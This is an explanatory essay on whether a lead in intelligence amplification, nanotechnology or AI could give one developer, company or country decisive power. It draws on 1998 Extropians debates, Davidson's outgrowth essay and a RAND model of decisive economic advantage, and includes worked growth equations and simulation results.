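# Could one developer's lead in intelligence amplification or nanotechnology put everyone else in its power?

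## The question and the two technologies

Some technologies help their owners build the next version of the same technology. Engineers use existing computers to design faster ones, and a workshop that makes machine tools can equip a second workshop. Writers on future technology have long suspected that this feedback could turn a small head start into an enormous one, and that whoever held it might end up with everyone else in their power. Two technologies come up most often. *Intelligence amplification* means raising the effective thinking power of people or teams through tools, biology, implants or help from artificial intelligence (AI). *Molecular nanotechnology* is a proposed kind of manufacturing that would place atoms or molecules precisely, using machines able to copy themselves.

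Anders Sandberg (1998), in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, illustrated the worry with two neighbours. One has good intelligence amplification, earns more with it, and spends the earnings on better equipment, which raises his earnings again. The other, who is not quite as bright, also improves but falls further behind. Sandberg's rule of thumb was that "exponential change makes differences grow exponentially", and he applied it to countries too. Many poor nations, he wrote, were doing reasonably well but looked almost static beside the rich ones, which could also afford more of the scientists and engineers who speed up growth.

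Sandberg, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, was writing to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would carry humans beyond their biological limits. Another member, den Otter, had warned there on 21 February 1998 that "the powers that be will crush us like worms" unless like-minded people organised before *the singularity*, a supposed future period in which change becomes too fast for ordinary people to follow. Four days later Paul Hughes (1998), in *Singularity or Holocaust?*, found the prediction hard to dispute and asked whether anyone saw it differently. Sandberg replied the next day with the example of the neighbours and a set of equations. He granted that open publication, the spread of technology and gifts from rich to poor all narrow differences, but doubted that they would be enough. In the same thread, the economist Robin Hanson (1998)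 applauded the attempt but disliked the method. He thought ordinary economics could handle all of these questions, and that anyone serious about them should start from standard growth models rather than make up equations.

A lead in either technology raises three questions. Does it give its holder power over other people, or only wealth? If it gives power, does it harm only the people, firms and states that lose out, or civilisation as a whole? And why has no company gained this kind of power over others? A big retailer may sell a million times as much as a corner shop, and it reinvests its profits in getting better at selling, yet it cannot give the shopkeeper orders.

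### Intelligence amplification

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, drew up the first large programme for making people better at thinking with computers. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He sorted the means into artifacts (physical objects, including computers), language, methods and training. Long division is an old example that combines all four, with pencil and paper as the artifacts, decimal numerals as the language, the procedure as the method, and the schooling that makes it automatic as the training.

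Engelbart credited the term "intelligence amplification" to W. Ross Ashby. He rejected it at first because he did not plan to raise anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it because a person and tools together would show more of what we call intelligence than the person could alone. In one of his examples, an architect designs a house on a screen while a computer redraws the hillside after each change. The computer also calculates that one window will cast glare onto the road on midsummer mornings.

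Engelbart's programme is relevant to leads because of whom he chose to help first. He picked computer programmers, above all those in his own laboratory. They would be building tools for people with hard intellectual problems and had such problems themselves, so each gain could speed up work on the next. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan and suggested giving groups of four to six people the freedom to improve their own programming. In a later account, he treated the mouse and on-screen windows as secondary products of the 1962 framework. He also described a "bootstrapping" strategy in which whole networks of organisations would build up their capabilities together, rather than one laboratory advancing alone.

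In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought this approach was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He argued that greater intelligence would speed up progress, which might include the creation of still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale. Vinge had hoped that amplification would also prove clearly safer, but he ended up unsure, and remarked that amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

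Later in 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians list. One contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) expected new ideas to leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. The contributor thought this might cause "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could while others hung back and others tried to hold things together.

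A loop of this kind doesn't necessarily grow without limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about self-improving machines, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or roughly how much thinking power you gain by using what you have to get more. Suppose a new tool makes its builders 10% better at building tools. If the next version adds 5%, the one after it 2.5%, and so on, their ability levels off about 21% above where it started. If every version adds 10%, their ability keeps doubling about every seven versions. Neither Engelbart nor Vinge had measurements to show which of these cases applies to people and their tools.

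### Molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler brought molecular nanotechnology to a wide public with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He begins the reissue, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), by observing that atoms arranged one way make soil, air and water, and arranged another way make ripe strawberries. In his view, all technology arranges atoms, and our methods, from chipping flint to machining aluminium, are still primitive.

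Drexler's alternative was the *assembler*, a molecular machine with an arm that would bring atoms or molecules to a chosen spot and bond them. The arm would use physical force to supply any energy the reaction needs. Ordinary chemistry mostly mixes molecules in a liquid and lets them collide. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes the idea for newcomers as something like an automated factory, with conveyor belts, computers and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster.

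An assembler alone cannot copy itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote Drexler's list of what else it would need. Ordinary chemicals can supply materials and energy, given machinery to process them. A long, bumpy molecule can carry instructions like a punched paper tape, and a reader can turn the bumps into movements of the assembler's arm. A device that combines the tape, the reader and several arms can hold instructions for making all its parts, including the tape, and use them to build a copy of itself. The number of devices doubles with each round of copying, so thirty rounds make about a billion if the materials and energy last.

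Copying adds machines without improving them, so any improvement would have to come from what the machines make. Drexler thought that assemblers could expand their own toolkits by building new tools, although *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that he denied they could build everything that could exist. They might also build computers, which would connect nanotechnology to intelligence amplification. Billy Brown, in *RE: Major Technologies*, another message to the Extropians list, imagined the first owner of a general-purpose assembler spending a few days on factories, then turning to weapons and to supercomputers that would run "engineering AIs" to speed up design. Within weeks, he thought, the owner's equipment would surpass everything that existed before, and anyone who built an assembler later would be "on the same curve, but well behind you". Brown assumed that Drexler's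 estimates of construction speed were right and that software would be good enough to do the engineering. No one has built a general-purpose assembler, so his timescale of weeks is extrapolated from a design.

### How to measure a lead

Suppose two firms make the same product. The first makes 200 units a year, the second makes 100, and both double their output every year. The *absolute gap* is the difference between their outputs, 100 units. The *ratio* is the first firm's output divided by the second's, which is 2. The *doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double, here one year. A *lead* is how far the first party is ahead, measured in time unless stated otherwise. The second firm will need a year to reach 200 units, so the first has a one-year lead.

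After three years, the firms make 1,600 and 800 units. The gap has grown from 100 to 800, but the ratio is still 2 and the lead is still a year. Sandberg's maxim about growing differences therefore holds here for the gap but not for the ratio. The same lead in time also matters more when growth is faster. If output doubled every three months, a firm one year ahead would make sixteen times as much as its rival.

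*Diffusion* is the spread of knowledge or technology, by any route, from those who have it to those who do not. For example, a firm might buy a rival's machines, read its patents, hire away its engineers or steal its drawings.

### Being ahead and being in control

A developer can have a large lead in a technology without having power over everyone else. Being ahead, being able to dominate and choosing to dominate are separate conditions, and much confusion comes from treating one as another.

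*Subjection* means being exposed to another party's power, whether or not that party uses it, without effective means to refuse or resist. If a village's only water comes from a neighbour's well, and the village can neither seize the well nor dig another, it is subject to that neighbour even if the neighbour has been generous. A *decisive strategic advantage* is superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chose to. A state would have one if it could quickly disarm every rival without fear of retaliation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government that no country could defy.

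Sandberg gave an example of power without the wish to use it in a reply the next day to a claim that flesh could not survive the singularity. He suggested that very powerful beings might find the Earth inconvenient, with too little energy and too much gravity, and leave to consume asteroids. The people left behind would be unharmed, but they would still be in those beings' power if the beings could return at any time and do as they pleased. Such beings would hold a decisive strategic advantage without having set up a singleton. A singleton could also form without a technological leader, if every state agreed to a common government.

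### From a lead to a catastrophe

Five things have to happen in turn for a developer with a lead to become a danger to the world. The lead must grow, and it must grow faster than the technology's spread to others can erode it. It must free the developer from needing other people as suppliers, customers or workers. That independence must become power over them, and the developer's use of that power must harm some or all of them. Any of these steps could fail. If each had an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%.

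Growth may stop early. Hanson's 2008 essay *Fund UberTool?* describes a circle of tools in which each helps improve the next. Short circles with strong links can produce a burst of joint improvement, but Hanson held that such bursts usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) set a demanding economic test, that a technology can bring explosive growth soon only if it greatly raises the rate of return on investment.

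A leader's advances may spread fast enough for others to keep up. Vinge noticed that losers in the modern world tend to adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, and Engelbart's laboratory never pulled away from the rest of computing, despite its regenerative feature. Governments and firms can also help advances spread. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

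The leader may still need everyone else. Philip Witham had argued on the Extropians list that helping others was in the leader's own interest. Trade would help ordinary humans catch up to some extent, and whoever brought the world up with them would grow faster as a result. Hughes answered that nanotechnology would make the "haves" largely self-sufficient, at least until they ran into some new limit on resources. They would then have no economic reason to keep the "have-nots" around, and might see them as competitors and future threats. His argument depends on self-sufficiency, which is rare even among living things. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo observes that bacteria copy themselves only with the support of the food web around them. He adds that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which is slow.

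Independence may not bring power over anyone, since even a hermit can be self-sufficient. Sandberg thought that a continuous range of players, from the strongest to the weakest, would be fairly stable, because the leader would face some near-equals and many weaker parties who could ally against it. He feared a jump ahead planned in secret, which could make one player dominant before the rest had time to react. In that case the leader might not need independence, since a state with an irresistible weapon could dominate suppliers it still relied on.

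Harm is the last link, and the one that follows least automatically. Sandberg reasoned that the strong have little cause to destroy the weak as long as the weak cannot hurt them, because even when the strong no longer benefit from sharing, breaking off contact is easier than killing. If the weak can strike back, for example with a cheap weapon of terror, the strong have a motive to neutralise them, and he listed extinction, policing and "subtle brainwashing" among the means. These outcomes differ greatly in scale. *Civilisation-level harm* means extinction or lasting damage to the prospects of humanity as a whole. A lead that ruined every rival firm, or even ended the independence of several states, could fall well short of that.

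## How a lead grows or shrinks

As the example of the two firms showed, a lead of fixed length is worth more when growth is faster. If two developers follow the same exponential curve, the ratio between them depends only on the lead and the doubling time:

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every twelve months, a developer with a four-month lead is a third of a doubling ahead, or about 1.26 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, 16 times as capable. The follower reaches every milestone four months after the leader in all three cases, but the leader can do more in those four months when capability doubles faster.

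The formula only works for something that can double, such as factory output or a stock of machines. It is harder to apply to intelligence, because nobody has a unit for measuring whether one team is sixteen times as intelligent as another. Sixteen times the computing power may produce far fewer than sixteen times as many discoveries.

Steady exponential growth keeps the ratio between the leader and the others constant. The ratio changes only if something passes between them, or if growth speeds up or slows down.

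### Sandberg's diffusion model

In his 1998 message, Sandberg put his doubts about diffusion into an equation:

Y′ₙ = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ)

Here Yₙ is the wealth or capability of one party, Y′ₙ is the speed at which it grows, and ΣYᵢ is the total for all N parties. Each party grows at rate k by its own efforts. Diffusion is represented by l, the fraction of everyone's total that flows to each party per year, and m measures how much givers lose by sharing. If m is 0, they lose nothing, as when an author puts a paper online, and if m is 1, they lose exactly what the receivers gain, as when people hand out cash.

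Subtracting one party's equation from another's cancels the inflow lΣYᵢ, which is the same for both, so the absolute gap between them grows at rate k − lmN. Adding all the equations shows that the total grows at rate k − lmN + lN. That is lN faster than the gap, so the gap as a share of the total shrinks at rate lN, however much a party loses by sharing.

Suppose two parties start with 10 and 5 units, and let k be 0.10, l be 0.02 and m be 0. After 30 years they have about 550 and 450 units. The gap has grown from 5 units to about 100, but the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.22, and the lead in time has shrunk from about 4.4 years to about 1.4.

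Sandberg looked only at absolute gaps. He wrote that differences remain but do not grow when givers lose nothing by sharing, but his formula makes them grow at rate k when m is 0, as he concluded himself a few lines later. He argued that helping others would not close the gap unless the leaders also slowed themselves down. In the example, the gap would stop growing only if m reached 2.5, meaning the giver lost two and a half units for each unit given away. The total would then grow at only 4% a year instead of 14%. The ratio between the leaders and the others, however, falls even when m is 0. If power depends on relative strength, his equation is less worrying than he thought.

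In the equation, however, everyone receives the same absolute amount of help, which is a larger proportional gain for weaker parties. At the start of the example, each party receives 0.3 units a year, which is 3% of what the leader has and 6% of what the follower has. In practice, a laboratory with a hundred engineers can probably use more published research than a laboratory with one. If each party received help in proportion to its own size, both would grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio would stay at 2.

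Sandberg also gave every party the same k. Suppose instead that the leader grows at 15% a year by its own efforts and the follower at 10%. Without diffusion, the ratio between them would reach about 9 after 30 years and keep climbing. With the diffusion from the example, it would settle at about 2.85. So diffusion of this kind can limit the ratio even when the leader is permanently faster, as long as the leader cannot shut it off.

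### Increasing returns

Hanson wanted standard growth models instead of invented equations, and referred readers to the growth and productivity section of the *Journal of Economic Literature*. He admitted that he had not yet learned the field properly himself. Sandberg accepted the criticism and called himself an amateur in economics.

How a lead changes depends heavily on whether there are *increasing returns*, meaning that a larger party grows at a higher percentage rate. Sandberg's 1998 equation does not allow for them, but his 2009 review, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a later survey of economic models, notes that most of the models in Sandberg's review do not spell out how AI would fit into standard economics, which is the gap Hanson had complained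 of.

A simple equation with increasing returns is y′ = y², where y is a party's size. A party's percentage growth rate then equals its size, so a party of size 1.1 starts out growing at a rate of 110% and a party of size 1 at 100%. The solution is y = y₀ / (1 − y₀t), where y₀ is the starting size and t is time. At t = 0.8, the two parties have reached about 9.2 and 5, a ratio of 1.8. At t = 0.9, they have reached 110 and 10, a ratio of 11. The ratio started at 1.1, so most of the increase came after t = 0.8.

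The follower reaches every size about 0.09 units of time after the leader, so the lead in time stays constant. But the follower needs 0.5 units to double from size 1 and only 0.05 to double from size 10, so the same lead covers more and more doublings.

Just after t = 0.9, the leader's size goes to infinity, which no real economy can do. Weaker returns only postpone this. Replacing y² with y to the power 1.1, for example, moves the time at which a party that starts at 1 reaches infinity from t = 1 to t = 10. The equation can therefore describe only a limited period, and how long that period lasts matters as much as how fast growth is during it.

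### What a ceiling does

If technology has a limit, the leader reaches it first and everyone else then catches up. Suppose no firm can make more than 1,000 units a year. One firm makes 20 and another makes 10. Both nearly double their output each year at first, then slow down as they approach the limit. (This is the *logistic curve*, which biologists use for populations that run out of food.) The gap between the firms starts at 10 units and widens to about 174 after six years. After ten years, the firms make roughly 954 and 912 units, so the gap is down to about 42, and it continues to shrink towards zero.

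Sandberg also considered this possibility, which he called a "sigmoid" singularity. He suggested letting k and l decline as a party grew, and expected differences to shrink once everyone neared the same ceiling. Ordinary economics would then probably apply again, because working together would benefit the parties more than fighting. His suggested formula, which divides k by 1 + Yₙ, slows growth to a roughly constant amount per year rather than stopping it, but the ratio between the parties still approaches 1.

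A ceiling protects the followers only if the leader doesn't turn its advantage into a lasting one before they catch up. In the example, the leader makes 44% more than its rival in year six. If it used that year to take control of the only mine that both firms need, the rival's later progress would be of little use.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) combines increasing returns, diffusion and ceilings in an analysis of national economies. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of both mental and physical work. A factory owner today can spend profits on machines but cannot manufacture workers. With AGI, output can buy more labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects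 this feedback loop, added to existing ones, to make growth keep accelerating, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

He illustrates the argument with the same equation as above, adding a constant to set the speed. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year. The larger is then about 14 years ahead. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, and both countries are still on the same curve, 14 years amounts to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times the size of the other's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

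Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade with each other grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the American share to about 72%. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and started from 1%. America and its allies already have a thin majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%.

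No country is self-sufficient. Firms in many countries carry out steps in making advanced chips, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to do some of them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to win better terms. The argument depends on both sides losing about the same proportion of their output. If the leader relied on more foreign steps than its rivals did, its share of world output would fall.

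Davidson found diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When a company sells a robot abroad, foreign engineers can take it apart. American AI firms would also want to sell their services to German factories, which already have the buildings, machines and workers. Many of the new robots would therefore be built in Germany and could build others there. A government could forbid such sales, but it would make its own country poorer in the short run and would have to overrule its own companies. Davidson thought a small group that had seized power might forbid them anyway, as might a bloc of allies determined to outgrow authoritarian states.

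Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed this in the discussion under the forum version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that leaks, spying and taking apart foreign products happen at human speed, so if the leader were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, whatever others copied would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Kokotajlo had been picturing followers with much weaker AI or none. Davidson granted that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lag could make copying too slow. But he expected the followers to get roughly equal AI once that explosion slowed, and if building up industry then took many more years, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two phases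 to overlap, which would leave no gap between them in which to catch up.

A majority bloc could also split. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thought that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

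Even a country that succeeded would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could first claim resources that nobody owns. These include nearly all of the Sun's energy, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output when it expanded into space might take 90% of the solar system, and would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. It is unclear whether it could take a larger share of the solar system than it had of world output, since other countries would see what was happening and have strong reasons to object.

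### Could one company do it?

Davidson thought a single company was less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still found it surprisingly plausible that one could. A company is better coordinated than a country and could refuse any sale that gave away its technology. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then have to use that monopoly to build physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up.

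The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. In the essay, Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and he thought the company would probably fail.

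After a reader questioned his starting point, Davidson decided to count from the end of the software explosion, since the company's AI would be much better by then. He sketched a more plausible version in which the company had a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and robots that doubled in about a month at first and then faster. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months takes between ten and eleven doublings, or one every 17 days on average. Davidson still thought the company would probably fall short, though he was less confident than before.

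Existing firms could also hold out for a share of the gains. ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, might wait six months and deal with a rival instead. The government would also have strong reasons to step in, because industrial strength on this scale could become military strength. Davidson set military responses aside, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to him that nuclear weapons already let countries with small economies resist much richer ones.

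### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Davidson left open how strong diffusion is. In a February 2026 report for RAND, an American research organisation, the economist Tobias Sytsma models diffusion together with the forces that widen a lead to see which is stronger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) compares two economies, a leader and a follower. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. A head start that fades is only a "first-mover advantage".

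The model tracks the gap between the two sides in four things. *Technology* is how good each side's AI and methods are. *Deployment* is how widely its economy uses AI. *Hardware* is the computing equipment, data centres and power available to run AI, and *capital* is everything else, such as buildings and ordinary machines. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. A gap in this model therefore widens only when the ratio grows, unlike the absolute gaps in Sandberg's equation.

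Write T, D, H and K for the four gaps and Y for the gap in income per person. A side cannot run more AI than its hardware allows, so let U be the deployment gap that counts in practice, which is the smaller of D and H. In slightly simplified notation, Sytsma's equations are:

T′ = head start + aT + βU

D′ = head start + ρT + bD − τ × (any excess of D over H)

H′ = head start + μY + cH

Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + U)

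The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes on its own. If a is −0.14, for example, diffusion closes half of the technology gap in about five years. If a is positive, the gap widens on its own, because better AI helps its owner make still better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. The other numbers describe how the gaps affect one another. AI's makers learn how to improve it from its wide use (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). Income pays for more hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ). The head starts last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade.

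Capital may adjust quickly or slowly, and hardware may be plentiful or scarce, which gives four cases.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | Technology and deployment decide whether gaps widen, and income follows at once | Gaps widen if income buys hardware fast enough |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same test applies, but the income gap opens later | Technology, hardware and capital decide together |

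With plentiful hardware, the technology and deployment gaps close after the head start if a + b is negative and a × b is greater than β × ρ. In other words, the gaps must fade faster than they rebuild each other. Sytsma calls the loop in which each gap rebuilds the other the development flywheel. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so a × b is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps grow, even though each would fade if left alone. In Sytsma's simulations b is always negative, so the condition fails whenever a is positive.

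Scarce hardware limits the leader but can also protect it. Income now buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, and wider use brings better technology and more income. For the gaps to close, a × (c + μ) must be greater than β × μ, and a + c + μ must be negative. Suppose a and c are both −0.2 and β is 0.9. If μ is 0.01, the left side of the first condition is 0.038 and the right side is 0.009, so the follower catches up. If μ is 0.1, they are 0.02 and 0.09, and the follower falls further behind. A leader that puts enough of its income into data centres can therefore keep widening its lead even when its rivals soon learn to build equally good AI.

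### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He set the lowest value for a at −0.30, guided by the usual assumption that research knowledge loses about 15% of its value each year. He based b on smartphone adoption, which rose from 10% to 50% in four years, and c on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He let μ range from 0.003 to 0.1, to match spending between 0.3% and 10% of national output on AI hardware. He found no precedent for β and ρ, and let each vary from 0 to 1.

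The highest value for *a* matters most. Sytsma started from an estimate that better software doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months. He then supposed that automated research would quadruple this speed, that half of software progress would count towards general technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader despite copying. This gave an *a* of 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.50.

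Sytsma uses the label *DEA-100* for runs in which a decisive economic advantage produces a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. To reach that gap, the leader would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. With a gap that large, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's output. Sytsma does not think the exact cutoff matters, and reports that lowering the threshold to 50 would raise the share of runs that meet it by only about one percentage point.

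He ran 4,000 simulations, with these outcomes after 20 years:

| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but not to 100-fold | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
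| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the gaps close, but it enlarges the gaps that would have widened anyway. Slow capital delays that widening. In the middle group, the gaps are widening, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

The table's four-in-five share of runs in which the lead keeps growing depends on the range Sytsma chose for a, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that a real lead will keep growing. Sytsma drew a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about five eighths of the runs. A positive a builds in an intelligence explosion, and every run with one must diverge. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an explosion, 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware, and two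 did so through the development flywheel, which tends to run short of hardware as deployment grows. Roughly counted, a hundredfold gap appeared in nearly 80% of the runs with an explosion and in between 5% and 6% of those without one. The model is therefore little help in estimating how likely extreme dominance is until someone can determine whether a is positive, which depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

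In Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion take only three years.

### Acting early or late

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. He tried two policies, each in a weak, medium and strong form. *Full-stack denial* combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

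Without an intelligence explosion, denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 30.1% of runs in its weak form, 67.5% in its medium form and 92.8% in its strong form, though these percentages come from only about 80 runs. With an explosion under way, even strong denial prevented the gap in only 11.5% of runs, and where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Containment did worse throughout. Its strong form prevented a hundredfold gap in 19.3% of runs without an explosion and 0.8% of runs with one.

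Policies did poorly against explosions largely because Sytsma assumed they could change a only slightly. Strong denial lowers a by 0.06, while a can be as high as 0.50, so in most explosions a stays positive and the explosion continues. A policy that cut a by more would do better, but nobody has measured how far real export controls could reduce it.

Strong denial prevented about a quarter of explosion cases when the follower acted at the earliest point Sytsma tested, more than twice as many as when it acted at a fivefold gap. He concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. This is less clear in cases without an explosion, where strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points and only weaker denial became much less effective with delay.

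Acting early is difficult because a lead that will fade can look just like one that will grow. Sytsma suggests that governments watch the feedback as well as the size of the lead: how fast deployment is spreading, how much income goes into hardware, and how much AI improves through use. If a follower waits until the income gap is obvious, it may be too late to act, but responding to every small lead would mean imposing many unnecessary restrictions.

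The model has only two sides, with no third countries or alliances, and no explicit trade in goods or services. It therefore cannot be used to test Davidson's point that the rest of the world might band together and outgrow the leader. It also measures income rather than military power, and Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force anyone to do anything.

He also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If some tasks still needed people, adding AI would bring diminishing gains, and the loops that run through deployment would weaken. Sytsma worked out a version with imperfect replacement and found that a decisive advantage was still possible, though its timing and form would probably change.

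Finally, his equations are linear and have no technological ceiling, so a gap that starts to widen by itself never stops widening. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, many of these gaps would level off at a large but finite ratio.

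## Inequality between companies today

Sytsma treated a hundredfold gap in income between two economies as his sign of extreme dominance. Companies often differ in size by far more than that, and the smaller one usually stays independent. Companies differ much less in productivity than in size, and economists still argue about how much they differ in market power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers to a rival.

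### Size

Amazon became the world's largest company by revenue in 2026, ending Walmart's twelve years at the top, according to Fortune (2026). Reporter.gr's *Οι 30 μεγαλύτερες εταιρείες του κόσμου βάσει εσόδων το 2026* lists Amazon's revenue as $716.9 billion and Walmart's as $713.2 billion. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30.4 million American businesses with no employees in 2023. Their combined revenue was nearly $1.8 trillion, an average of just under $60,000 each, so Amazon's revenue is about twelve million times that of the average business with no employees. A corner shop that sells $700,000 worth of goods a year has about a millionth of Amazon's revenue.

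Researchers once studied firm sizes mainly through public companies, which numbered fewer than 11,000 in the United States in 1997, out of about 5.5 million firms. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used census counts of all of them and found that their sizes roughly follow a *power law*:

share of firms with at least s employees = (s₀ ÷ s)^α

Here s₀ is the smallest size counted and α sets how quickly firms become rarer as size increases. Axtell's estimate of α was very close to 1. When α is exactly 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law, firms with at least 1,000 employees are ten times as common as firms with at least 10,000. Adding up his size classes from the top gives a rough check. Each size in this table is about nine times the one above it, so Zipf's law predicts about one-ninth as many firms at each step.

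| Employees | Firms with at least this many, 1997 | Times fewer than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 841,288 | |
| 122 | 75,824 | 11.1 |
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 10.2 |
| 9,842 | 842 | 8.8 |
| 88,574 | 54 | 15.6 |

The law is fairly accurate until the last step, where it predicts about 94 giants and there were only 54. Kondo, Lewis and Stella tested it with better statistical methods on confidential census records up to 2012, and rejected it in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (2018). A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of firm sizes form a bell curve, fitted better even among most of the very large firms. The published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), found that a combination of the two kinds of distribution fitted better still. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) reports that researchers disagree in the same way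 about other countries.

Chance is enough to produce a lognormal distribution of firm sizes, provided each firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Suppose many equal firms each have an even chance, every year, of growing by 25% or shrinking by 20%. After 40 years, about one firm in 900 will have had at least thirty good years and grown to at least 87 times its original size. About as many will have had at least thirty bad years and shrunk to 1/87 of their original size or less, so firms in the first group will be at least 7,500 times as large as those in the second. This gap arises without increasing returns, so a huge difference in size is weak evidence that being large helps a firm grow faster.

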